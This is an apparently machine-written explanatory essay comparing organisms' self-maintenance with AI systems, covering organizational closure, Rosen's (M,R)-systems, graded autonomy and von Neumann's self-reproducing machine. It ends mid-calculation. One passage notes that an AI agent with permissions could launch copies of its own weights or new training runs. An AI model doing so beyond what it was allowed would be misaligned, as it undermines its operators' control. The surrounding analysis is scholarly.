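# Whether current AI systems could maintain, repair and reproduce themselves as living organisms do

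## What organisms do to stay alive and what an AI system consists of

Living organisms keep themselves alive by taking in food, building and replacing their own parts, holding their internal conditions steady and adjusting to new surroundings, and they produce offspring that do the same. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do a lot of work that used to need a human mind, but they run on computers that people build, power and repair. Whether AI systems could come to maintain, repair and reproduce themselves as organisms do is a question for theoretical biology, engineering and economics. Much of the disagreement arises because people mean different things by "self-repair", "reproduction" and "autonomy", so this section first explains what these terms mean for a real organism.

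People have both a theoretical and a practical reason to ask whether AI could maintain, repair and reproduce itself. The theoretical reason is that some biologists and philosophers hold that an organism has its own goals only because it has to keep itself going, and that a computer program has nothing comparable. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues on this ground that present methods are extremely unlikely to produce general intelligence, which for Jaeger includes setting one's own goals. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) goes further and denies that any purely computational process could have the self-producing organization of a living thing. The practical reason is that an AI system that needs people for electricity and spare parts stops when people stop providing them, so some forecasters treat AI that could survive without humans as a separate milestone.

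### The upkeep of a single cell

Living things consist of soft components that constantly degrade, as Bich (2024) stresses in *Organisational teleology 2.0*. A bacterium such as *Escherichia coli* therefore has to keep rebuilding its parts and cannot shut down its processes and persist as a stone can. Hofmeyr (2021), in *A biochemically-realisable relational model of the self-manufacturing cell*, sorts the working parts that do this rebuilding into three classes, each of which depends on the others for its production.

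Through metabolism, a cell takes in nutrients, breaks them down into small building blocks (amino acids, nucleotides, lipids) and joins these into large molecules such as proteins and DNA. Enzymes, which are proteins that speed up particular reactions, do the joining.

A newly made protein is a chain of amino acids that must fold into a particular three-dimensional shape before it can work, often with help from other proteins. Many proteins then have to join into larger structures such as the ribosome, which makes the cell's proteins. Genes specify the order of the amino acids but do not encode the folding. Jaeger points out that folding is a physical process that works correctly only in a tightly regulated interior, since it depends on temperature, acidity and salt content.

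So the cell's interior also needs upkeep. Transporters, which are proteins in the cell's membrane, carry ions and nutrients in and waste out. But transporters are themselves folded proteins, and metabolism makes the lipids of the membrane they sit in, so the transporters and the interior need each other to keep working.

Brown and Vittadello (2024), in *Studying self-organisation across the biosphere with process-enablement graphs*, turn this into a diagram with a test for every arrow. An arrow runs from one process to another if the second would not be happening without the first and the two physically interact for some time. In the cell, making molecules provides the raw materials for assembly, and assembly provides finished enzymes in return, so the two processes enable each other. Assembly and the interior also enable each other. Assembly contains a smaller circle, in which an intact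 membrane keeps in the ions that folding needs and certain folded enzymes keep the membrane intact.

Cells grow and then divide. *Chromosome segregation in a minimal bacterial cell*, a simulation study, gives a timetable for this process in a bacterium with a very small genome.

In that study, the cell starts copying its DNA five minutes into the cycle and finishes at minute 50. It has doubled its volume by minute 65 and has divided in two by minute 105. Two copying complexes move along opposite arms of the chromosome at about 100 base pairs a second each, together copying about 540,000 pairs in 45 minutes. Each daughter cell inherits a copy of the DNA and a share of the working ribosomes, enzymes, transporters and membrane.

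A cell still depends on its surroundings. Craig Venter's laboratory cut a bacterium's genome down to 438 protein-coding and 35 RNA-coding genes. The resulting cell, JCVI-syn3.0, is alive, but it lacks the pathways for making essential metabolites and has to take up complex nutrients from outside, according to *Exploring lipid diversity and minimalism to define membrane requirements for synthetic cells*. Every organism needs outside supplies, so an AI system's need for them does little to distinguish it from living things.

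### Four abilities and organizational closure

Self-maintenance is a system's use of its own activity to keep itself in existence and working order. Four abilities are worth keeping apart.

**Self-repair** means restoring or replacing damaged parts. In a cell, it barely differs from ordinary turnover, because the metabolism that made an enzyme also makes its replacement. Working around damage without fixing it is compensation. For example, *E. coli* has several systems for taking up potassium, and if one broke but the others still took up enough, the cell would be compensating for the damage.

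**Self-regulation**, or homeostasis, means keeping internal quantities within the range in which the system survives. *Osmolytes Contribute to pH Homeostasis of Escherichia coli* reports that *E. coli* keeps its internal pH, a measure of acidity, at about 7.4 to 7.8 while the external pH ranges from 5 to 9. Because the pH scale is logarithmic, this means acidity varies ten-thousandfold outside the cell but only by a factor of about 2.5 inside. After a sudden dose of acid, the internal pH drops, then largely recovers in under a minute.

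**Adaptation** is a more lasting change in a system's parts or behavior that fits it to new conditions. When mild acid persists, *E. coli* makes more of the enzymes that use up protons, shifts toward sugars that yield less acid, and changes the mix of fats in its inner membrane so that fewer protons get through. *Identification of Genes Required for Growth of Escherichia coli MG1655* describes the whole response.

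**Self-reproduction** means building a new working system of the same kind, including the machinery needed to build another. Cell division is an example. Putting a file onto an existing computer is only copying, because the computer was already there.

The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined the word autopoiesis for a system that continually produces the components of which it consists. Brown and Vittadello take Varela's later version, which has three criteria: the system has a semipermeable boundary of molecules, a network of reactions inside the boundary produces the boundary's components, and the network in turn depends on the boundary to hold its molecules together. What lasts in such a system is the organization, while matter passes through it. Bich and Arnellos (2012), in *Autopoiesis, Autonomy, and Organizational Biology*, quote an inequality by the embryologist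 Paul Weiss that captures this:

V(S) ≪ V(A) + V(B) + … + V(N)

Here V(S) is the variance of the whole system, and the terms on the right are the variances of its parts. The whole system hardly fluctuates, even though its parts fluctuate a great deal.

The related idea that matters most for machines is organizational closure, which depends on the notion of a constraint. *Glycemia Regulation* (Bich, Mossio and Soto, 2020) defines a constraint as a structure that affects a process but is not changed by it for as long as the process takes. A pipe constrains the flow of water, and an enzyme constrains a reaction. Over longer times pipes corrode and enzymes fall apart, so something has to renew them. A plumber replaces the pipe, whereas the enzyme is renewed by other constraints in the same cell, whose own renewal depends, perhaps through several steps, on that enzyme. A system has organizational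 closure when each of its constraints is produced or renewed by other constraints in the same system.

If every process in a finite diagram has at least one arrow coming in and one going out, the diagram contains a cycle. The proof uses the longest path that never visits a process twice. The first process on that path must have an arrow coming in, and that arrow must start from a process already on the path, because otherwise the path could have been longer. The arrow therefore completes a cycle. Brown and Vittadello use this result to show that the smallest closed systems are exactly the cycles, so an investigator can search for closed systems by looking for cycles.

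A candle flame maintains itself in a limited sense. Its heat vaporizes the wax and keeps the gas hot enough to burn, and the rising air draws in fresh oxygen. In candles, tornadoes and the water cycle, processes sustain one another in a loop, but these systems do not necessarily produce the constraints that shape those processes. For example, the wick shapes the flame, but the flame does not make the wick. According to *A Tale of Two Principles*, the older definitions by Varela and by the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen do not clearly separate a cell from a candle flame.

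Bich and colleagues list the parts of a standard feedback loop: something that sets the normal range, a sensor, a detector that compares the reading with the range, a controller, and an effector that changes the quantity. A heating system with a thermostat has all of these, and so, roughly, does the body's control of blood sugar, with the pancreas as a sensor and the liver and muscles as effectors. But the heating system does not make its own sensor or repair its own boiler. *The Triadic Principle of Biology* makes the general point that two things that influence each other form a feedback loop, but they have organizational closure only if together they produce and maintain what makes their operation possible.

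The thermostat also gets its target from outside. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, observe that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all behave stably, but the norms behind that stability have different origins. A user or designer gives the thermostat its function. In an organism, steady blood sugar is a means to staying alive, and the body lets it vary when that helps it survive. Bich and colleagues admit that it is unclear what sets the body's normal range.

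Not everyone accepts that closure gives an organism purposes. Villalobos and Ward (2015), in *Living Systems*, note that a flame also depends on some gases in the air and is unaffected by others, yet nobody concludes that it values oxygen. Cuciniello (2026), in *What teleology (if any) does the Organisational Approach naturalise?*, finds that the basic closure account does ground goals in ordinary causes, but it yields a narrow view in which self-maintenance is the only goal. Either way, a modest version of the contrast holds, since a cell dies if its acidity strays too far, whatever any observer thinks, whereas a room at 12 degrees is too cold only for somebody or something that needs it warmer.

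### The parts of a deployed AI model

A large language model, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, is essentially a file of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which determine how the model behaves and usually stay the same once it is in use. The file does nothing on its own. Before the model can answer a question, a server has to load the weights into the memory of specialized chips, which then carry out enormous numbers of multiplications to produce the answer.

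The chips need electricity, which reaches them from a power plant through transformers and power supplies, usually with batteries or generators in reserve. Nearly all of that electricity becomes heat, which fans, pumps and chillers have to carry away. Software passes requests to the model, divides the work among servers and checks for faults. Technicians replace what breaks, engineers update the software, and managers decide which model runs and for how long. The system also depends on utilities, chip factories and makers of drives, cables and pumps, and on the customers or investors who pay for it.

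Running an AI model draws power, heats the chips and adds to their wear, without restoring any of the hardware. The model's output can help maintain or copy the system, especially in an AI agent, a program in which an AI model plans and acts over many steps with tools. (The term does not imply agency in the biological sense.) With the right permissions, an agent can rewrite the software that serves it, restart a crashed program, move work off a faulty machine, start a second copy of its weights on a rented server or launch a training run that produces new weights. It can also change a cooling system's settings, if the system takes commands over a network, and order a new pump, but at present a technician would usually have to install the pump.

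An AI agent can act directly on its software and weights, but mostly not on its chips, power and cooling. This follows from how people design computers. Jaeger describes the aim as separating software from hardware as cleanly as possible, so that one machine can run many programs. A cell makes the machinery that reads its genes by reading those genes, whereas running a language model produces no chips. The separation also gives AI systems an advantage over cells, because a model can run on another computer from an intact copy of its weights after the first computer burns out.

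Whether an AI system can maintain itself depends on where one draws its boundary. If the system includes the company, its staff and its suppliers, it already repairs itself and builds new hardware, but only because it includes the people who do that work. For a comparison with organisms, the sensible boundary includes the weights and the software and hardware that run them, and excludes people and suppliers. A cell has a clearer boundary because it builds its own membrane.

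### Two meanings of autonomy

Companies often call AI agents autonomous, and biologists say the same of bacteria, but they mean different things. In *Autonomy*, Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007) sorted the uses of the word into two groups. Behavioral autonomy is the capacity for stable or flexible action in an environment, typically without ongoing human intervention. A system can have it even if a designer built the system and set its task. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, for example, used the word for robots that carry their energy and computing on board. A system has constitutive autonomy if it produces and sustains itself as a distinct thing.

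Almost any robot meets the behavioral standard for autonomy, which could make the word meaningless, while the constitutive standard excludes almost everything except organisms. Researchers also disagree about whether autonomy comes in degrees. Varela held that a system either is autopoietic or is not. The philosopher Mark Bickhard counts any active contribution to a system's own persistence, so for him autonomy comes in kinds and amounts. Froese and colleagues lean toward a scale, perhaps running from simple feedback through homeostasis to autopoiesis, but concede that nobody has yet defined the steps precisely enough to use the scale for measurement.

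Working without supervision and maintaining oneself are different kinds of autonomy, and a system can have one without the other. A coding agent may work unsupervised all day, but it runs on electricity that people supply. A yeast cell in a brewery is closely supervised and kept at a temperature somebody else chose, but it makes its own enzymes and membrane. Theorists of the organism use "biological autonomy" to mean self-maintenance plus the ability to act on the surroundings for one's own continued existence, as a bacterium does when it swims toward sugar.

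### Four questions to ask of any system

Descriptions such as "self-healing" or "self-replicating" can be accurate and still leave out most of what a biologist would want to know: what is renewed, who or what renews it, from what supplies, and who decides what counts as working order. Suppose a program in a data center detects a dead server and moves its work to another. The program restores the service but leaves the server dead, so it compensates for the failure without repairing it. It uses spare machines that somebody bought and installed. The operator, who has promised customers a certain level of service, decides what counts as working order. Here are the same four questions for a bacterium and for a deployed AI model under ordinary commercial conditions.

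| Ability | System | What does it renew? | Who or what does the renewing? | From what supplies? | Who or what decides what counts as working order? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-repair | Bacterium | Enzymes, ribosomes, membrane, DNA | The cell's own enzymes and ribosomes | Nutrients and energy from its surroundings | No one; a cell with too many failed parts dies |
| | Deployed AI model | Failed chips, drives and pumps; faulty software and files | Technicians for hardware; engineers, programs or AI agents for software | Manufactured spare parts; backup copies | The operator, through service targets and tests |
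| Self-regulation | Bacterium | Internal acidity, salt balance and energy supply | Transporters and enzymes | Ions and nutrients | The range in which the cell survives |
| | Deployed AI model | Chip temperature, voltage and workload | Cooling equipment, power supplies and control software | Electricity, with air or water for cooling | Chip makers and operators, who set the limits |
| Adaptation | Bacterium | Its mix of enzymes and membrane fats | Its own gene regulation and metabolism | Available nutrients | Whether the cell goes on living and growing |
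| | Deployed AI model | Weights, through retraining; saved notes and instructions between trainings | Developers and their training programs, sometimes with AI agents | Data, computing time and electricity | The developer, through training objectives and tests |
| Self-reproduction | Bacterium | The whole cell, including the machinery that builds | The parent cell | Nutrients and energy | Whether the daughter cells live and divide |
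| | Deployed AI model | The weights and software, by copying; the hardware, by manufacture | Operators or AI agents for copies; factories and building crews for hardware | Existing computers for copies; the chip supply chain for new machines | The operator, who decides whether another copy is worth running |

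## Theoretical arguments that computers cannot maintain themselves as organisms do

People do most of the repair work on a deployed AI model and set the standards for what counts as working order. This may only reflect how companies build computers today, but several biologists and philosophers have argued that it follows from what a computer is. Some of their premises describe present designs and others would apply to any machine, so the scope of each premise needs checking.

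### Self-manufacture and goals

Jaeger's main argument runs roughly like this:

1. An organism manufactures itself. Its enzymes, membrane and other constraints produce one another.
2. If it stops doing so it dies, so it has a goal that nobody gave it, which is to go on living.
3. An algorithm does not manufacture itself. People supply its instructions, its objective, its data and the computer it runs on.
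4. An algorithm therefore has no goals of its own and only ever acts on somebody else's behalf.

Jaeger then uses this conclusion against artificial general intelligence, a further step that needs premises of its own.

Jaeger holds that self-manufacture is necessary but not sufficient for biological agency. An organism must also act in ways that suit its surroundings, which requires an internal structure that anticipates the results of its actions. This structure can be very simple, as in a bacterium that swims up a sugar gradient. The bacterium has evolved machinery that responds to rising sugar concentration, which usually means more food ahead.

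Large language models pick up abilities that nobody programmed, but Jaeger argues that people still set the models' goals, though less directly, because somebody chose the task of finding patterns in text and completing phrases. This fairly describes current systems. An AI agent can split a broad instruction into smaller goals and drop some of them, but a user gave the instruction and a developer chose the training objective.

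The weak point in Jaeger's argument is the inference that a goal supplied by people cannot be the system's own. A bacterium did not choose its appetite for sugar either; it inherited the machinery from its ancestors. Someone defending Jaeger could answer that the appetite belongs to the bacterium because the bacterium now depends on it to survive and keeps the machinery going through its own activity. But if that is the test, the origin of a goal no longer matters, and a machine that people designed and switched on could later have goals of its own, once it made its own parts and would stop running if it failed to. The claim that algorithms do not manufacture themselves is about the machines that have existed so far.

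In *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, Soto and Sonnenschein (2025) emphasize origins more. They point out that flames appear spontaneously, whereas every organism comes from an earlier organism and carries a history. If descent from organisms were a strict requirement, no machine assembled by people could meet it, whatever the machine could do. However, the earliest living things cannot all have had living parents, so descent looks more like a typical feature of life than a condition for it.

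### Code and matter

Jaeger also argues from the way cells use their genes. Alan Turing's mathematical model of a computer has a tape of symbols and a head that reads one symbol at a time, then writes and moves according to a table of rules. In a universal Turing machine, the rules can be on the tape, so a single head can run any program. Ordinary computers approximate this design. Jaeger thinks cells work differently, because reading the genome helps to produce the enzymes that read it, and so the common comparison of the genome to the tape and the enzymes to the head fails. The theoretical biologist Howard Pattee called this arrangement semantic closure, in which the symbols help to build the machinery that interprets them and that machinery maintains the symbols.

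A program has no such relation to its chips. Jaeger writes that, apart from using electricity and taking up space, a program affects the physical world only through its users or through motors and other effectors, and that somebody outside has to supply the interface in both cases. The same applies to a program in a robot that somebody else builds.

But DNA does nothing without machinery either. The cell differs in having made the machinery itself, and whether a system makes its own effectors does not depend on whether its controller is digital. Jaeger comes close to saying so, since the stated way out is for an algorithm to generate its own hardware according to its own goals. Jaeger lists three obstacles to this:

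- Nobody knows what computing architecture would give a system goals of its own.
- The system would need a kind of computing that stays general-purpose without a strict line between software and hardware. Chips modeled on nerve cells are a tiny step in that direction.
- It would need far more adaptable materials. The best available include chips whose circuits software can rearrange, but only within limits that the manufacturer set.

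Jaeger doubts that anyone will overcome these soon, if at all. These are engineering obstacles, though, and none of them amounts to a proof.

The demand for computing with no line between software and hardware is also open to question. John von Neumann's design for a self-reproducing machine keeps a written description apart from the machinery that reads it. Even in cells, the code is partly separable from the machinery. Craig Venter's laboratory made its minimal bacterium by synthesizing a genome chemically and putting it into a bacterium of another species, which then became the kind of cell the new genome encoded. So far, though, the genome has to go into a cell that is already alive. López-Díaz and Gershenson note that nobody can yet build a fully autonomous cell from scratch.

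Soto and Sonnenschein argue that agency is probably inseparable from living matter. A hammer can be wood or steel as long as it drives nails, they write, while an organism's functions are inseparable from its particular proteins, DNA and membranes. If so, no machine built from other materials could have agency. But the evidence is that all known agents are made of living matter, which we would also expect if life on Earth were the only self-manufacturing system anyone has examined.

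### Mortal and immortal computation

Separating software from hardware also has the advantage that a model can outlive its computer. In 2022 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called ordinary computation immortal because, as *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) quotes him, "The knowledge does not die when the hardware dies." In a mortal computation, the learned settings are useful only on the particular piece of hardware that learned them, and are lost with it. The same paper explains that ordinary computers avoid this because engineers fix a standard set of basic instructions and manufacturers make many different chips that carry them out. A program written in those instructions runs on any such chip.

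Jaeger argues that this durability leaves an algorithm with nothing at stake. It spends no energy on persisting, and people can store, erase and reload it without affecting how well it works. *Mortal Computation* (2023) suggests that general intelligence, at least, may require mortal computation.

*Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023) objects that immortal computations do not exist and never have, because software is only a configuration of hardware. This is physically correct, since every copy of a set of weights sits in some particular memory chip. But the practical advantage remains as long as somebody can put a second chip into the same configuration.

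Suppose that a million computers each hold a copy of a model, that a computer lasts five years on average and fails at a constant rate, and that nobody builds any more. With n computers running, the average wait until the next failure is 5/n years, then 5/(n − 1), and so on down to 5 years for the last one. The average time until the last copy disappears is therefore

5 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) years.

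This gives 5 years for one computer, about 37 for a thousand and about 72 for a million, even if the power stays on throughout. Going from a thousand copies to a million adds only about 35 years. So copying protects "immortal" software very well against the loss of any one machine but poorly against the end of computer manufacturing.

### Whether imitating self-production is enough

Jaeger grants that software can imitate self-production but thinks such imitations fall short of life. In a cellular automaton, a grid of squares that change state by fixed rules, patterns can build copies of themselves. In some formal systems, operations can rewrite the rules of the program they belong to, which captures the circularity of organizational closure.

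Part of the case concerns today's AI designs, which do not use these methods. A language model has an enormous number of weights, but its architecture is too "flat" for constraints to build further constraints in a hierarchy, and adding more weights does not change that.

Jaeger also argues that a program's instructions and computing environment stay fixed, even when its output is surprising, whereas an organism keeps constructing new constraints on itself. This distinction is less clear for programs that rewrite their own rules. The interpreter that executes those rules stays fixed, but so do the laws of chemistry that govern a cell. Jaeger answers that physical law does not determine which constraints a cell will build. But the rules of a programming language also do not determine which program somebody will write in it, so this difference seems to be one of degree.

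A simpler objection is that simulating self-maintenance does not maintain the computer running the simulation. *From Maps to Metabolism* takes this point from the philosopher John Searle, who remarked that a computer simulation of a rainstorm does not drench anyone. Likewise, a simulated cell can keep renewing its simulated membrane while the memory chips that hold it wear out. This would hold for any present or future computer, and it means that a self-producing pattern in software is not by itself a self-maintaining AI.

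Searle's argument does not rule out physical repairs by programs that control equipment. *From Maps to Metabolism* extends the argument to robots on the grounds that a camera only gives the program more symbols and a motor only turns symbols into movement, so the robot understands no more than the program did. But this extension concerns understanding and consciousness. If a program directs a robot arm to fit a new fan in a server, the fan cools the server whether or not anything understood how to install it.

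### Rosen's closed loop

Jaeger's remaining reason is mathematical. The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen argued in *Life Itself* (1991) that no Turing machine can fully model an organism. If he was right, no software could fully model a cell, however skilled the programmer.

Rosen began from the observation that a cell's metabolism needs catalysts and that the metabolism itself makes them. The model, called an (M,R)-system for metabolism and repair, has three processes:

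- **Metabolism**, *f*: A → B. Enzymes (*f*) turn nutrients (A) into products (B).
- **Repair**, Φ: B → *f*. Repair machinery (Φ) uses the products to make new enzymes.
- **Replication**, β: *f* → Φ. A further component (β) makes new repair machinery. Rosen's "replication" means only this, and has nothing to do with offspring.

Something now has to make β, and if a fourth component did, something would have to make that component too. Rosen's solution was to let one of the metabolic products do the job of β. Metabolism then makes β, β makes the repair machinery, and the repair machinery makes the enzymes that carry out metabolism, so only the nutrients come from outside.

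Rosen used Aristotle's terms, in which nutrients are a material cause (what is changed) and an enzyme is an efficient cause (what brings about the change). An organism is "closed to efficient causation" because it makes all its own efficient causes, though it takes in material causes from outside. López-Díaz and Gershenson treat this closure as essentially the same property as organizational closure.

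The repair machinery Φ turns the special product *b* into the enzymes *f*, so Φ(*b*) = *f*. The trick with β works only if no other possible Φ would give the same result. In that case, *b* and *f* together determine Φ, and *b* can serve as a rule leading from *f* back to Φ. Otherwise, the rule is ambiguous and the loop does not close. *An applied mathematician's perspective on Rosennean Complexity* (2017) objects that, contrary to what Rosen suggested, nothing in the basic design of metabolism and repair guarantees this condition, and proposes treating it as a postulate about living things. *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* (2016) adds that the model has no membrane and that Rosen never worked through an example in chemical notation.

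Rosen's claim about computers depends on a strict definition of "simulable", which *Closing the Loop* (2024) quotes. A function is simulable if some Turing machine, given any valid input, halts with the right output on its tape. Rosen called a system a mechanism if it is simulable throughout, and set out to prove that no closed system is a mechanism.

Chu and Ho reconstruct the proof in *A Category Theoretical Argument against the Possibility of Artificial Life* (2006). It compares two ways of modeling a system. An analytic model comes from measuring the whole system. For example, one can describe a car by its speed and number of passengers, then add its mileage and fuel to refine the description. A synthetic model joins separate models of the parts. Every synthetic model is also analytic, but an analytic model is not always synthetic. In a mechanism, every analytic model is also synthetic.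 Chu and Ho show that this is equivalent to a finite list of measurable states determining everything the system will do, at least statistically.

Rosen then supposes, for the sake of contradiction, that the closed loop is a mechanism. The enzymes, the repair machinery and the products would each have their own list of states, and the combined lists would describe the whole system. Rosen argues that one cannot recover the loop from these lists, and concludes that the loop is not a mechanism.

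### Objections to the proof

Chu and Ho conclude that the proof is wrong and that some of its central notions are ill defined. They object that Rosen never says how to get from a list of states to a diagram of arrows, even in ordinary cases. Without such a procedure, it is hard to know what the failure to recover the closed loop would mean. *Integral Biomathics* summarizes another of their objections, that the machines Rosen contrasts with organisms are not the ones a realistic account of artificial life would use. Landauer and Bellman, in *Theoretical Biology* (2002), say more bluntly that the mathematics is incorrect, the assertions remain unproven and some are false.

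Rosen's defenders include A. H. Louie, who replied that the critics were wrong and their conclusions irrelevant. Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009) said the claim's status was uncertain and preferred to call it "Rosen's conjecture". They also expressed closure in the lambda-calculus, a notation in which functions can act on functions, including themselves, and suggested that this could lead to computer simulations of closed systems.

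The lambda-calculus, which has the same computing power as a Turing machine, can handle circular definitions. For any function F, it contains an expression X with F(X) = X. To construct X, define W(x) = F(x(x)) for every x, and let X be W(W). Then W(W) = F(W(W)), so X = F(X). A circular definition therefore does not in itself prevent computation, although a computer that tries to write X out in full may never finish.

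That possibility matters less than Rosen's definition suggests. A program that controls a power station is meant to keep running, not to halt with a final answer, and so is a cell. Jaeger's own definition of an algorithm does not require it to halt. If closure means only that a simulation would run indefinitely, it does not stop computers from simulating organisms for engineering purposes.

Some theorists also claim that autopoietic systems are non-computable. *Towards Autopoietic Computing* (2010) notes that this is hard to prove from the theory of autopoiesis alone and that supporters derive it from Rosen's result, so the claim depends on Rosen's proof being sound. Chu and Ho point out that Maturana and Varela themselves illustrated autopoiesis with a computer model. In any case, non-computability would be a poor mark of life, because some simple mathematical problems with no circular organization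 are also non-computable.

Rosen's proof is weak evidence, because several refutations have been published and there is no agreed repair. Even if the proof is sound, it would show only that no program can fully simulate an organism, not that no artificial system could maintain itself. An AI together with factories that made all its chips, robots and power plants would be a physical system, as a cell is. If closure prevents full simulation of a cell, it would prevent full simulation of this system too. The system would then not be a machine by Rosen's definition, which covers only systems a Turing machine can simulate, but it could still make its own parts.

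### Autonomy without being alive

A different reply to Jaeger is that a system can be autonomous without being biologically alive. Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, uses Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde's definition of agency, which requires an agent to distinguish itself as an individual, be the source of its own activity, and regulate that activity by norms that come from its own conditions of survival. Tomczyk argues that some groups of people can meet these conditions, and that a person working closely with a smartphone or a computer program can meet them as a single system, although none of these systems is alive as a whole.

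Social groups produce norms that steer their members. Even a simple queue does this, and organized groups maintain whole structures of norms. The systems theorist John Mingers objects that groups do not produce their members, which closure would require, and that people can leave a group or belong to several at once. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann had avoided this problem by treating communications as the components of a social system, so that messages give rise to further messages. Mingers answers that Luhmann never explains how the messages arise from the people.

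If the argument works, it shows that a system can be autonomous without being an organism, but not that an AI system can be. Tomczyk acknowledges that it is the living parts that meet the conditions on activity and norms. Tomczyk treats wholly artificial systems as a separate question and does not rule out that they could be autonomous.

Tomczyk also describes how the source of a movement can be inside or outside a system, depending on where an observer draws the system's boundary. When a cat moves her newborn kitten closer to keep it warm, the kitten is not acting, because its mother is the source of the movement. But if an observer treats the cat and kitten as one system, the source is inside it. Similarly, an AI system can be made to look self-repairing by counting the technician who repairs it as part of the system.

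### A graded account

López-Díaz and Gershenson avoid asking whether a system simply has agency or lacks it. They separate four conditions that people often run together:

| Condition | What the system does | What falls short of it |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Produces and maintains the constraints it needs to continue, while taking in matter and energy | Order that depends on constraints the system does not maintain, as in a flame |
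| Goal-directedness | Tends toward states in which it stays viable, and makes up for disturbances | Pursuing a goal that somebody else assigned, or merely settling into equilibrium |
| Agency | Adjusts its dealings with its surroundings in anticipation, using structures it maintains itself | Feedback control with sensors and targets that somebody else fixed |
| Open-endedness | Creates new variables, senses or ways of acting, and so changes what can matter to it | Tuning parameters within a fixed range of possibilities |

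In the organisms they mainly discuss, each condition builds on the ones above it in the table, but they do not claim that every system must follow this order. For example, a virus evolves but does not maintain itself outside a host, and a conventional machine can pursue a goal very effectively without autonomy.

López-Díaz and Gershenson argue that a trained language model by itself has no biological autonomy because it does not make or maintain its hardware, energy supply, training, sensors and effectors, or the norms by which it could succeed or fail at surviving. Jaeger would agree. But López-Díaz and Gershenson also hold that closure does not require particular materials, and that present machines depend on outside upkeep because of how they are designed, not because self-maintenance is impossible for them. A language model could become one component of a larger system that renewed the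 parts it depended on, and any claim of agency would then be about the larger system.

They also suggest a way to test such a claim. An investigator declares the boundary of the system, lists the constraints it depends on and records which of them come from outside. The investigator then disrupts a constraint and observes whether the system restores it, replaces it or works around the loss. The claim is weaker if a host or an experimenter supplies the missing part. For a data center, this means disabling a server and seeing who replaces it.

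One of their proposed measures, the Semantic Closure Index, looks at "interpreters", the structures that turn signals into consequences for the system. It gives each interpreter a weight W for its importance to the system's viability:

index = (total W of interpreters that work and that the system itself maintains) ÷ (total W of all interpreters)

A hypothetical AI service might have four such structures, its chips, power supply, cooling controls and serving software, with AI agents maintaining only the software. With equal weights, the index is 1/4. If the investigator gives the chips ten times the weight of each of the others, it drops to 1/13. Nobody has settled how to choose the weights, and López-Díaz and Gershenson call their measures preliminary. They suggest reporting the evidence for each constraint separately instead of relying on a single score.

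Under the graded account, self-maintenance in AI therefore depends on which parts a system renews, and how many. The account also allows that a factory can build robots without being autonomous. López-Díaz and Gershenson hold that a system reproduces in the full sense only if it passes on the constraints that let its offspring maintain themselves.

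## Mathematical models and simulations of machines that copy and repair themselves

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could build offspring that could also reproduce. According to the lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, he began by observing that a factory is more complicated than what it makes, so manufactured things seem bound to get simpler with each generation. Organisms, however, have offspring as complicated as themselves, and their descendants can become more complicated. Von Neumann wanted to know whether machines above some threshold of complexity could do the same.

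### Von Neumann's design

Von Neumann, in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a lecture from 1948, described a machine with four working components and a description of them. In one common lettering they are:

- **A, the constructor.** Given the description of a machine, it builds that machine.
- **B, the copier.** It duplicates a description without interpreting it.
- **C, the controller.** It runs A and B in the right order, puts the results together and starts the new machine.
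- **D, the payload.** This is any other machinery on board, and it plays no part in reproduction.
- **G, the description.** This is a string of symbols, such as a long tape, that describes A, B, C and D.

A machine cannot copy itself from a complete plan of itself that it carries if each symbol of the plan takes at least one symbol to describe. The plan is part of the machine, so it would have to contain a plan of the plan, and so on without end. If the body takes n symbols to describe, a plan of length L that covers both the body and itself needs at least n + L symbols, which is more than L.

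Von Neumann avoided the regress by leaving the plan out of the plan. G describes only A, B, C and D. The machine uses G twice, once as instructions for A and once as a string of marks for B to duplicate. B needs no description of G, because G itself is there to copy. One cycle of reproduction goes like this:

1. C switches on A, which reads G and builds a new A, B, C and D from parts in the surroundings. This new body has no description yet, so it could not reproduce.
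2. C switches on B, which copies G symbol by symbol.
3. C inserts the copy into the new body.
4. C detaches the new machine and starts it.

M stands for A + B + C + D, and G = d(M) is its description. The constructor builds M by following d(M), and the copier makes a second d(M). The offspring, M + d(M), is identical to the parent, so it can repeat the cycle.

By the same reasoning, a machine can pass on changes to its description. If a copying error turns d(M) into d(M′), the next constructor to read it builds M′, and the copier gives M′ the altered description. The change persists as long as M′ contains a working A, B and C. An error in the payload's description usually leaves reproduction intact, while an error in the constructor's description often prevents further reproduction. Damage to the body alone does not pass to the offspring, provided the machine can still read and copy G.

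Cells also use the description in their DNA twice, reading the genes to make proteins and separately copying the DNA. Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová point out in *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) that von Neumann drew this distinction before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

### What the design takes for granted

The argument shows that it is logically possible for a machine to build a complete copy of itself, and it does not depend on Rosen's disputed theorem. But it assumes a lot about the machine's surroundings. *Dalek* (Xie, 2026) sets out the assumptions of the 1948 version. The machine is surrounded by many ready-made parts, and von Neumann specified only how each part responds to a stimulus. The environment supplies energy and motion. The description also must not change while B copies it, which is why the machine copies a tape instead of examining its own moving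 parts.

Von Neumann's machine assembles parts but makes none of them, so its parts closure is zero on the strictest count. In the 1949 lectures printed in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, he acknowledged that taking the parts as given left out half of the problem, and perhaps the more important half.

To make the argument exact, von Neumann later moved the machine into a cellular automaton in which each square has 29 possible states. The machine builds by using a movable arm to change the states of blank squares. Cotler and colleagues report estimates of 50,000 to 200,000 squares for the whole machine. Umberto Pesavento and Renato Nobili published the first full implementation in 1995, using a slightly different automaton with 32 states. Their machine has a body of 6,329 squares and a tape of 145,315, and it takes about 63 billion steps to copy itself.

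In such a world blank squares cost nothing and every square follows the rules perfectly. Suppose instead that each of the 151,644 squares came out wrong with probability ε, and that a single error spoiled the copy. The chance of a working copy would be

(1 − ε)^151,644.

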